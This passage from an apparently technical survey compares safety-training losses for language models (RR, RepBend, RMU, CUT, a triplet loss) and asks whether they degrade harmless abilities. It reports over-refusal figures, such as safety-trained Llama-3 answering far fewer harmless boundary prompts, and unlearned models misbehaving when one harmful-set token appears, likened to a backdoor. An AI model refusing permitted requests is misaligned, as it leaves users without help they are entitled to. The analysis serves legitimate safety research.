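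RepBend's loss has no lower bound, so a loss of zero has no special meaning. The distance term can keep falling for as long as training moves harmful hidden states further away. The clustering term reaches its limit when all the hidden states in $A$ point the same way. They may still differ in length, so at that limit they would lie on a single ray, with an effective rank of 1.

Yousefpour and colleagues intend this clustering, because they want the model to respond to every harmful request with the same kind of refusal instead of something random. Their choice of data helps because harmful requests followed by a refusal count as safe text but also belong to $A$. The first term holds the hidden states of these examples in place, so the other harmful hidden states can turn towards them.

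RepBend's loss sets no limit on how far harmful hidden states can move, which weakens the case that the change stays confined to harmful content. Suppose that moving harmful states by one unit also moves harmless ones by $s$ units. Leaving aside the clustering and KL terms, the loss still falls whenever $s$ is less than $2\alpha$, however far the harmless states have already moved. In RR, the harmful term goes flat once the harmful states are at a right angle to their original directions, and after that only the retain term acts. RepBend depends on someone stopping the training in time. Yousefpour and colleagues report that it is sometimes sensitive to the weights on its loss terms, and Simko and colleagues say it needs careful stopping criteria.

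### The triplet loss: relative distances

Simko and colleagues put a margin back. Let $\mu'$ be the average of the new harmful hidden states in the current training batch. Their loss for each harmful text is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(d(h'_{\text{harm}},\mu')-d(h'_{\text{harm}},h_{\text{harm}})+m_h\big)$$

and for each harmless text it is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(d(h'_{\text{ret}},h_{\text{ret}})-d(h'_{\text{ret}},\mu')+m_b\big)$$

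The total loss also includes a KL term like RepBend's. The distance $d$ is a balanced mix of Euclidean and cosine distance, but cosine distance is at most 2, so it contributes little compared with the margins of $m_h=1500$ and $m_b=500$.

The harmful part of the loss is zero when each harmful hidden state is at least 1,500 closer to the batch average than to its own old position. A state that training has moved by 2,000 must therefore lie within 500 of the average, while one that has moved by 10,000 can be as far as 8,500 from it. So although the loss pulls harmful hidden states together, it can reach zero without reducing their variance if the whole group moves far enough.

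The harmless part requires a harmless hidden state to be at least 500 closer to its old position than to the harmful average, which is a much weaker condition than staying put. A state that starts 2,000 away from the harmful average can move 750 straight towards it, 3,750 at a right angle to that direction, or any distance directly away from it without penalty.

The KL term therefore provides most of the protection, and it acts on the model's output on harmless text, even if the hidden states change. Simko and colleagues say they require only that the most probable next tokens stay close to the original ones, not that the hidden states for harmless text match exactly.

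They compare the three later methods by four properties that they want the new hidden states to have:

| Property the loss promotes | RR | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless hidden states stay near their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful hidden states move away from their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless and harmful hidden states move apart | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful hidden states become similar to one another | No | Yes | Yes |

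The last property is meant to stop the model from giving detailed answers to harmful requests and to encourage uniform refusals or warnings. The table lists what each loss promotes, which can differ from what training achieves. For example, Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend moved harmful and harmless hidden states apart, especially in later layers, although no term in its loss requires this. The first row also omits a large difference in strictness, since RR penalises any movement while the triplet loss allows a lot of it.

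### Why harmless inputs should be spared

For texts in the retain set, the designers' argument is very strong. RR puts its adapters only in layers 0 to 20 of Llama-3 and freezes the later ones. If the retain term kept every hidden state of a harmless text unchanged at layer 20, the later layers would receive the same input as before and produce the same output. CUT similarly updates only three layers and measures its loss at the last of them. In practice the retain term never reaches zero, but a small value leaves only a small difference for the later layers to amplify.

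For texts outside the retain set, the argument needs another basis, possibly the size of the space. There seems to be plenty of room to put harmful content elsewhere, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A push along a random direction should therefore barely affect any particular harmless feature.

However, hidden states aren't random. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises existing methods for disturbing hidden states without regard to the features in them, even though different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping subspaces. The request about stage money shares features such as printing, paper and money with the request about banknotes, so moving the banknote request away from all of its old features would also move it away from the shared ones.

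Low-rank updates offer some protection too. A rank-16 adapter responds to only 16 directions in its input, and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average 1/256 of its squared length along them. Zou and colleagues chose LoRA over changing the weights directly because it made training more stable and preserved more of the model's existing behaviour. But they put adapters in every linear layer of 21 transformer layers, and when a harmless request resembles a harmful one, its hidden states overlap with the directions the adapters learn to detect far more than random vectors would.

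RR's training is also short, at 150 steps with a batch size of 16, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. This limits the damage it can do, though RR evidently still changes harmful hidden states greatly.

### The scores

The best evidence for this view is that ability scores changed so little in Zou and colleagues' experiments. The Open LLM average in the table combines the scores from the six tests below it.

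| Test | Llama-3-8B | With RR | Mistral-7B | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM average | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
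| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |

An earlier defence, which trained Mistral-7B against one particular attack, lowered its MT-Bench score to 6.00 and its Open LLM average to 61.2. RR harmed general ability much less. Llama-3 also kept its ability to call software functions, scoring 74.8 before RR and 76.0 after. Some changes in individual scores don't show in the averages. HellaSwag fell by about two points in both models, and Mistral's average stayed level only because other scores rose, GSM8K most of all.

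Gray Swan AI, the company where Zou and several co-authors did this work, later combined RR with other methods of controlling hidden states in a version of Llama-3-8B called Cygnet. Cygnet scored 8.21 on MT-Bench and 71.9 on the Open LLM average, both higher than the original model. A model can therefore have this kind of training without an overall loss of ability, but the other methods may have caused the improvement or offset a loss caused by RR.

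Yousefpour and colleagues trained models with several methods themselves and averaged each model's scores on eight ability tests. On Llama-3-8B, the average fell from 67.1 to 66.6 with RR, 65.9 with RepBend and 54.8 with RMU. RMU's larger drop could come from its single target point, which would fit the order of the three results, or from using the method outside its purpose. RMU was designed to remove narrow areas of knowledge, and here it had to cover harmful requests of every kind, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

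### What the retain set leaves out

The retain term directly protects only what the retain set contains, so the choice of texts matters a great deal. Yousefpour and colleagues showed this by testing over-refusal on two collections of boundary prompts. Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their retain set, but not the harmless part of WildJailbreak. On XSTest, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 85.1% of requests and the RR model that Zou and colleagues released complied with 85.8%. On WildJailbreak, compliance fell from 92.0% for the original model to 52.4% for the RR model.

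Yousefpour and colleagues then trained their own RR model on data that included harmless WildJailbreak requests, and it complied with 89.2% of the test requests from that collection. This is what one would expect if the retain set determines which harmless requests the model still answers, though other details of the training may also have differed. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern more mildly, with compliance falling from 100% to 82.0% in the released RR model and to 97.6% in the retrained one.

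Zou and colleagues saw a smaller effect on ordinary requests. They found that RR raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 non-toxic requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. They point out that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests. Still, Llama-3's refusal rate nearly tripled, while its benchmark scores hardly changed.

The choice of retain set also affects how much ability the model keeps. When Zou and colleagues left refusal examples out of it, Llama-3 complied with 0.6% of harmful requests under attack instead of 2.5%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

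Some spillover follows from how language models process text. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that open with the same words have identical hidden states until the wording differs. Zou and colleagues apply their harmful loss term to the user's request as well as the answer. If the banknote request were in the harmful set, this term would push the hidden states of its opening words away from their old values, and the same states in the stage-money request would change too. If the stage-money request were in the retain set, the retain term would pull those shared states back toward their old values, and training would result in a compromise between the two terms.

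A single word can trigger the effect in unrelated text. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that unlearned models, including ones trained with RMU, can misbehave when a harmless question contains just one token from the harmful set. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in an unintended way. In their account, training teaches the model to associate such tokens with the target vector, and the association persists when the tokens appear in harmless text. Adding small random noise to the hidden states of retain-set texts during training made the models more robust to these tokens, which suggests that an ordinary retain term protects too narrow a region around each example.

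The target that training pushes harmful hidden states toward can also affect answers to harmless questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target with a vector associated with truth. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned the harmful material, but they also answered TruthfulQA more truthfully, though its questions have nothing to do with weapons. If the change had stayed confined to harmful content, the choice of target shouldn't have affected those answers.

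Broadening the retain set to protect related subjects can make unlearning less effective. Li, Pan and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose but used Wikipedia articles instead, because CUT worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the harmful material. Similar texts tended to teach the model again what it was supposed to forget. With the Wikipedia articles, CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, scores held up well in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the harmful set.

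## The view that the change carries a hidden cost

CUT damages a model's abilities in virology and computer security, as one would expect if moving harmful hidden states also erased distinctions that legitimate questions need. On this view the damage is real but appears only in tasks that depend on those distinctions, and most benchmarks contain few such tasks. The strongest support comes from the theory of contrastive and supervised learning, developed mostly for image classifiers. Researchers have worked out which arrangement of vectors minimises a loss that groups examples by label, and which uses of the vectors work less well as a result.

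### Pulling together without spreading out

Contrastive learning on images usually needs no labels. Its positive pairs, the ones to pull together, are two altered versions of one picture, such as two crops. Other pictures serve as the negatives, to be pushed away. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the standard loss rewards as the number of negatives $M$ grows without limit. Let $f(x)$ be the vector for picture $x$, scaled to length 1, and let $\tau$ be a constant called the temperature. The loss minus $\log M$ then approaches

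$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a positive pair and $x^-$ is a random picture. The first term reaches its minimum exactly when both members of every pair have the same vector, a property called alignment. The second reaches its minimum when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere, if the data allow it, and this property is called uniformity. No model can have both perfectly on a finite set of pictures and their altered copies, because copies that share a vector leave gaps between pictures. Wang and Isola found that the two properties together agreed closely with how useful the vectors were for later tasks.

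A model can achieve perfect alignment simply by giving every picture the same vector. RepBend's clustering term is an alignment term that treats any two harmful requests as a positive pair, and no other term in its loss spreads the representations of harmful requests apart. Moving them all in the same direction can satisfy its distance term.

Even a loss that pushes examples apart can leave some directions unused. For *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained a standard contrastive model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that its 128-dimensional vectors barely varied along some directions. The researchers traced this dimensional collapse to two causes by studying networks simple enough to solve mathematically.

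One cause is a positive pair whose members differ too much. For a single linear layer with weights $W$, training follows the equation

$$\dot W = WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between separate pictures, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is the corresponding covariance of the differences between two versions of one picture. If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t)=W(0)e^{Xt}$. Along any direction where the versions differ more than the pictures do, $X$ has a negative eigenvalue and the weights decay towards zero. With an eigenvalue of −1, less than 1% of the original weight remains after five units of time.

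This applies fairly directly to RepBend. If a request about malware and a request about poison form a positive pair, their difference in subject counts as unwanted variation, and training should shrink the weights that carry it.

The other cause appears when the network has two linear layers in a row, even if positive pairs differ only slightly. Once the layers have aligned with each other, each singular value of the first grows as

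$$\dot\sigma_1=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,(v^\top Xv)$$

where $\sigma_2$ is the matching singular value of the second layer and $v$ is the direction they act on. Growth is proportional to current size, so directions that start small stay small and the output ends up with low rank. A LoRA adapter is also a product of two matrices, so similar dynamics may concentrate its update in a few directions. But slow growth can't remove a direction that the frozen original weights already carry, so this second mechanism is much weaker evidence that safety training narrows a finished model.

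Image researchers usually compute the contrastive loss on the output of a small extra network, the projector, and use the vectors from before it for later tasks. This partly protects those vectors from dimensional collapse. Jing and colleagues found that the vectors before the projector kept their full range of directions, while those of a model trained without a projector collapsed. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the same pattern and cites work in which the degree of collapse predicted performance on later tasks well. RMU, RR, RepBend and the triplet method all compute their losses directly on the hidden states, so they lack this protection.

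### One point per class

With labels, the result is more extreme. The supervised contrastive loss treats all examples with the same label as positive pairs and pushes different labels apart. In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved that this loss reaches its minimum if and only if every example in a class has the same vector and the $K$ class vectors form a regular simplex. The vectors in a regular simplex have equal length, add up to zero and all make the same angle with one another. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The cosine between any two class vectors is $-1/(K-1)$.

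The proof assumes that all vectors have the same length, that the classes are equally large, that $K$ is at most one more than the number of dimensions, and that the network can place any example anywhere. Under similar conditions, Graf and colleagues found the same optimum for cross-entropy, the loss that ordinary classifiers use. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that a variant of the supervised loss also has this optimum.

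Real classifiers get close to it if training continues long enough. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets well past the point where the classifiers got every training image right. They observed four changes in the last hidden layer, which they together named neural collapse. The variation within each class shrank towards zero, the class averages approached a simplex, the classifier's weight vectors lined up with those averages, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest average.

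Papyan and colleagues regard this collapse as beneficial. As the classes collapsed, the networks became more accurate on new images and harder to fool with small malicious changes. Collapse can therefore accompany better performance on the task the labels define, so any harm must be to performance on other tasks.

The number of labels determines how many dimensions are left for those other tasks. A simplex with $K$ corners spans $K-1$ dimensions, so a fully collapsed classifier with a thousand classes still has 999. Safety training has two classes, harmful and harmless, so full collapse would reduce the hidden states to two opposite points on a single line, with a cosine of −1 and an effective rank of 1. Later layers could then read from them only whether a text was harmful.

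### Chemistry questions with the same vocabulary

Graf's theorem describes the training examples, and a model could collapse those while still telling new examples apart. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied when this happens in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* In their model, each picture has a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not), a background and some noise, and a linear network learns from the class labels alone. Every solution that minimises the loss collapses the training pictures. With some of these solutions, a linear classifier can still identify the subclass of new pictures almost perfectly from the network's output. But with the solution that has the smallest weights, no linear classifier does better than guessing.

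Gradient descent seems to end up near that simpler solution. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-100 with only 20 broad labels, then tested whether its vectors still distinguished the 100 narrower ones. Accuracy on the narrow labels rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell. Accuracy on the broad labels never dropped, so it didn't reveal the loss.

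To apply this to safety training, we can describe each question by three numbers. Vocabulary is +1 for chemistry words and −1 for everyday words. Purpose is +0.3 for harmful and −0.3 for harmless, with smaller values because few words express purpose. Product is +1 for cleaning products, −1 for fertiliser and 0 for neither. We then find the linear map with the smallest weights that sends the harmful training questions to +1 and the harmless ones to −1, the two ends of the collapsed line.

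| Question | Vocabulary, purpose, product | Trained on the first three | Trained on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning products, to hurt someone | 1, 0.3, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fertiliser, to hurt someone | 1, 0.3, −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Train times | −1, −0.3, 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Cleaning products, to store them safely | 1, −0.3, 1 | 0.83 | −1.00 |
| Fertiliser, to store it safely | 1, −0.3, −1 | 0.83 | −1.00 |

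After training on the first three questions, the map has weights of 0.92 for vocabulary, 0.28 for purpose and 0 for product. The weight for product is 0 because both harmful questions must map to the same point. The two questions about safe storage map to 0.83, very close to the harmful ones, because vocabulary separated the training examples more easily than purpose did.

Adding one storage question to the training set changes the weights to 0, 3.33 and 0. The map no longer depends on vocabulary, and it places the question about storing fertiliser correctly even though that question wasn't in the training set. But the map still leaves out the product. A question that states no purpose, such as which cleaning products react with each other, moves from 0.92 to 0, halfway between the two classes. A well-chosen boundary prompt can therefore correct the dividing line, but it can't restore a distinction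 that the labels don't include.

Feature suppression is a related failure, in which easy features crowd out harder ones. Xue and colleagues proved a version of it for contrastive learning without labels. When the vectors have too few dimensions for all the features, the smallest-weight solution keeps those with the highest variance and drops the rest, including the class if its variance is too low. In one experiment, they added random bits to pictures of handwritten digits. The network learned the bits and learned the digits less well, so a classifier on its vectors identified only 61.2% of the digits correctly. Adding the supervised loss raised this to 79.4%. A rank-16 adapter also has few dimensions. If vocabulary and topic take up most of its 16 input directions, little may remain for purpose. This is only an analogy, because the proof doesn't cover adapters.

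### Better separation, worse transfer

The most thorough study of how much lost variation matters in practice is *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020). They trained eight ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to recognise the categories in eight other datasets, including foods, birds, flowers and car models.

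They measured class separation as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between examples of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all examples. Full class collapse gives 1. The table shows four of the nine losses, with accuracies in percent.

| Loss | ImageNet | $R^2$ | Cars, frozen network | Cars, fine-tuned network |
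|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Every alternative to softmax cross-entropy separated the ImageNet classes more and matched or beat its accuracy on ImageNet. On the new tasks, however, losses that separated the classes more generally did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation and average frozen-network accuracy across the nine losses. Accuracy dropped most on cars and flowers. A dataset of pet breeds was the exception, where slightly more separation helped a little. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so training had preserved many of the distinctions the task required.

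One comparison by Kornblith and colleagues is especially relevant to safety training because the benchmark score didn't change. They trained networks with cosine softmax at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but $R^2$ rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

The harm was limited to people who used the vectors as they were. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new task, the choice of loss hardly mattered, and the averages over all eight datasets stayed between 85.1% and 86.4% (last column of the table). This may be because the networks, when compared using CKA, differed mainly in their last few layers, which fine-tuning changes a lot anyway.

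More recent work also suggests that the right amount of collapse depends on the use. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of one image classifier. The more collapsed a layer was, the better it worked for detecting unfamiliar kinds of image (correlation 0.77) and the worse it worked for classifying them (correlation −0.60). A developer who mainly wants to catch harmful requests might accept that trade-off.

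Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, solved for the best arrangement when a loss mixes the supervised term, which gathers each class, with a self-supervised term that treats every example as its own class. With $m$ classes of $n$ examples and enough dimensions, the optimum always belongs to one family of arrangements. In it, two examples of the same class have a cosine of

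$$1-\delta^2\,\frac{mn}{mn-1}$$

for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta=0$ each class is a single point, and at $\delta=1$ all examples are equally far apart whatever their class. The mixing weight sets $\delta$, and the vectors worked better on new tasks when it balanced variation within classes against variation between them. Xue and colleagues saw the same benefit on CIFAR-100, where mixing in a self-supervised term raised accuracy on the narrow labels from 26.1% to 41.4%. None of the four safety losses has a term that keeps harmful texts distinct from one another.

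### How far the analogy goes

For harmful inputs, the theory fits RMU best, because RMU is designed to move their hidden states toward a single point, which is class collapse. It also fits RepBend, whose clustering term gathers harmful hidden states onto a ray. It fits the triplet loss less well, because that loss can reach zero without reducing within-class variance. Studies outside safety training support this distinction. *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (2025) reports that a triplet loss preserved about 2.4 times as much within-class variance as a contrastive loss on synthetic data and about twice as much on handwritten digits. *Variance & Greediness* (2026) reports a ratio of 2.2 on CIFAR-10 images. The theory gives no reason to expect collapse from RR, which has no clustering term.

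The collapse of the harmful class is mostly intended, but it can still cause problems. A model that maps all harmful messages to one point cannot reply differently to someone who asks how to take an overdose and someone who asks for malware, though they need different replies. It also cannot sort harmful messages by type, which a company may want it to do.

The analogy doesn't hold for harmless inputs. The supervised contrastive loss pulls the texts within each class together, while all four safety losses penalise changes to retained texts, either in their hidden states or in the model's output. So the two-point line isn't a minimum of any of the four safety losses. At most, the theory supports a collapse of the harmful class, with the retained texts still spread out as before.

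Collapse also takes a long time to develop. Graf and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, and even after 500,000 the loss was still slowly approaching its theoretical minimum. RR trains for only 150 steps, so theorems about where a loss has its minimum are weak evidence of what happens during its training, particularly because it starts from a trained model that already has many features instead of from random weights. This objection is weaker for the newer methods, since Simko and colleagues report up to 12 hours of training on one processor for the version of their method that also trains against simulated attacks.

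The training can therefore make the model worse for ordinary users without anyone noticing only if its effects spread from the harmful set to harmless texts that the retain set doesn't cover. This could plausibly happen in four ways, and each leads to a prediction that researchers could test.

### Routes to harmless inputs

Safety training could most directly harm other abilities through shared weights, since an adapter acts on any input that overlaps with the directions it responds to. If this effect matters, harmless texts unlike anything in the retain set, such as poems or legal contracts, should shift more when they overlap more with those directions. Their within-class variance should also fall further than it does after ordinary fine-tuning of the same length. If the change is confined to harmful content, both kinds of training should affect these texts similarly.

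The comparison should include refusal training, which may narrow hidden states too. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that, in a one-billion-parameter model, refusals that keep opening with the same words tend to concentrate the changes to hidden states in a few directions.

Boundary prompts face a second risk because the training must generalise to new wordings of harmful requests to be useful. Simko and colleagues tested this by rewriting harmful requests in random capitals and translating them into five languages. For each request, they took the version whose hidden states the training moved least and compared its shift with that of the original. On average, it moved 63% as far with RR, 70% with RepBend and 80% with the triplet loss. They count this as a success, but training that generalises this broadly could also affect harmless requests that share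 a topic or vocabulary with harmful ones. Simko and colleagues warn that a model may become incoherent when it mistakes a harmless input for a harmful one, with serious consequences in critical settings.

If this view is right, harmless hidden states should shift more the more similar they are to the harmful set, and over-refusal should increase too. The chemistry example suggests a more specific test, which is to add boundary prompts about cleaning products to the retain set. If the model has learned to use purpose instead of vocabulary, this should also protect questions about fertiliser. If it protects only questions about cleaning products, the retain set would need examples from every sensitive topic.

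Damage could also arise after the targeted layers. RR freezes the later layers, which are fitted to the original model's hidden states, and unfamiliar states can make the model produce gibberish. If the states for a harmless request shift slightly, the answer could degrade in a milder way. Each new token draws on the shifted states of all the earlier ones, so small errors can accumulate as the model writes. Long answers should then lose more quality than multiple-choice answers, and the loss should grow with length.

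Researchers could test whether unfamiliar hidden states cause the loss in quality by splitting the shift $h'-h$ into two parts, one along the directions in which the original model's hidden states normally vary and one outside them. If unfamiliarity is the cause, subtracting the outside part should restore most of the lost quality. If subtracting the part along the normal directions helps more, the later layers are receiving familiar states with the wrong meaning, such as a state for a question about storing bleach that resembles the state for one about poisoning someone.

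The last route affects what a model can learn afterwards. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a safety-trained model to sort questions about poisons by substance. If safety training has merged the hidden states for those questions, the new training has to rebuild distinctions that the original model already had. The results on image classifiers suggest that a linear classifier trained on the frozen hidden states $h'$ should do clearly worse than one trained on $h$, and that the gap should shrink or vanish when the whole model is fine-tuned with plenty of data. Safety training should therefore hinder later learning most when examples are few and the new subject is close to the harmful set. If the safety-trained model learns to sort the poison questions as well as the original does from the same few hundred examples, this route does no practical damage.

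## The view that geometry says little about ability

When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their image classifiers, the tightly collapsed networks did about as well on new tasks as the others. A sceptic of geometric measures would expect this, because effective rank and mean cosine describe where the hidden states lie, while ability also depends on the weights applied to them. If those weights change to match the hidden states, models with very different geometries can have the same ability.

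### The same information in a different shape

Take four hidden states with only two coordinates: (1,1), (1,−1), (3,1) and (3,−1). Both coordinates have the same variance, so the effective rank is 2. Rescaling the first coordinate changes the measures a great deal:

| First coordinate | Hidden states | Effective rank | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1,1), (1,−1), (3,1), (3,−1) | 2.00 | 0.58 |
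| Multiplied by 10 | (10,1), (10,−1), (30,1), (30,−1) | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Divided by 10 | (0.1,1), (0.1,−1), (0.3,1), (0.3,−1) | 1.06 | −0.28 |

The rescaling destroys no information, because the next layer can reverse it. Suppose that layer adds the two coordinates, which gives 2, 0, 4 and 2 for the original states. After the first coordinate has grown tenfold, a layer with weights of 0.1 and 1 gives the same four outputs. The same holds for any invertible matrix $M$. If training replaces every hidden state $h$ with $Mh$, and the next layer's weights $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, the output doesn't change:

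$$(WM^{-1})(Mh)=Wh$$

A refitted linear probe can adjust in the same way. If the hidden states have some variance in every direction, one choice of $M$ makes all the eigenvalues equal and raises the effective rank to its maximum, while another brings it arbitrarily close to 1. Only the ordinary rank has to stay the same. A fall in effective rank after safety training therefore does not prove that the model has lost information.

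The argument is slightly less exact for transformers, because attention and the feed-forward network rescale each hidden state to a standard length before using it. In the stretched example, (1,1) becomes 7.1 times as long and (3,1) 9.5 times, so after the rescaling no single $WM^{-1}$ gives exactly the right output for both. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve length, but they also leave effective rank and mean cosine unchanged. When a map does change these measures, new weights in the next layer can usually restore the old outputs only approximately.

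### The dispute over the narrow cone

Anisotropy gives the sceptic a precedent. Researchers first treated it as a defect, and then kept finding it in models that worked well.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) made the claim of harm in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They studied models that use one matrix of word vectors both to read words and to score the next word. Most of the vectors lay in a narrow cone, which they argued limited what the model could express. In their explanation, training pulls the vector of the correct next word towards the current hidden state and pushes all the other word vectors away from it. A rare word is almost never correct, so nearly every hidden state pushes its vector away, and the vectors of rare words end up close together. A penalty on the mean cosine between word vectors lowered perplexity, a measure of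 how badly a model predicts text, by 2.0 points on one dataset and raised translation scores by about one point on the 100-point BLEU scale.

These gains are evidence that the cone does harm, but the word vectors are weights, not hidden states. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found a similar cone in the hidden states of three early language models. In GPT-2, the hidden states of two random words had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh called this surprising because spreading out older, fixed word vectors had improved them, but didn't show that the cone harmed the models.

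In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) then traced the high cosines to a few coordinates. For each of four models, they split the mean cosine into contributions from the 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time to measure how much each affected the model's predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly affected predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

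Timkey and van Schijndel also tried such an invertible map, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between the resulting vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better than before in all but the early layers of BERT. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers represented word meaning poorly. Those layers did contain the information, but a few large coordinates had dominated the cosines.

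Rare words also don't fully explain anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found it in models that read and predict characters or bytes, where rare words shouldn't have this effect, and in every layer of the speech models they tested. Adding the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained layer made its attention sharper, so that it concentrated on fewer tokens. In a model they followed through training, the vectors that attention compares drifted along shared directions as attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may help by allowing sharp attention, but they acknowledge that they show only a correlation. "Inherent" in the title is also too strong, since one of their image transformers was close to isotropic.

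In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) trained models to be more or less anisotropic to test whether anisotropy is harmful. They found that applying the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues to hidden states moved the mean but left the variance as uneven as before. They therefore built a penalty from the covariance eigenvalues and used it while fine-tuning three BERT-family models on nine tasks. Training towards less isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, usually by less than one point. Some of that margin may come from tuning, because they could choose the penalty's strength for each task and ordinary fine-tuning had no such setting. But scores also tended to fall as isotropy rose, the opposite of what we would expect if anisotropy were harmful.

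Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that a linear classifier works best when the points for each label are tightly clustered, while isotropy requires equal variance in every direction. They adjusted word and sentence vectors directly to suit a linear classifier on four tasks. Over 1,000 updates, the vectors became more clustered and less isotropic, and the correlations between clustering and isotropy scores ranged from −0.81 to −0.98. Consistent with this, *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) had reported that centring each cluster of hidden states separately made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, though not GPT-2.

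A cloud of points can be isotropic and still have well-defined clusters, although Mickus and colleagues conclude that it can't. For example, three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have equal variance in every direction in the plane. The two properties conflict when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, because $K$ tight clusters have nearly all their variance along at most $K-1$ directions. Safety training is such a case, with two classes and thousands of dimensions.

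In April 2026, Bernas and colleagues added an account of how anisotropy develops. For ten language models, they found the main directions in which hidden states varied early in training. They then compared how much of the gradient, the signal that updates the weights, lay along those directions and along an equal number of other directions. Early in training, the main directions often received at least ten times as much, so training strengthened directions that were already dominant. At the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, the ratio fell from 20.6 early in training to 1.6 late in training.

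Bernas and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may be a natural regulariser, helping an oversized model generalise by confining it to fewer directions. These tests don't confirm that, because they measured gradients rather than performance on tasks. The mechanism they describe also operates mainly in early training, while safety training starts from a finished model.

### Refusal as a simple distinction

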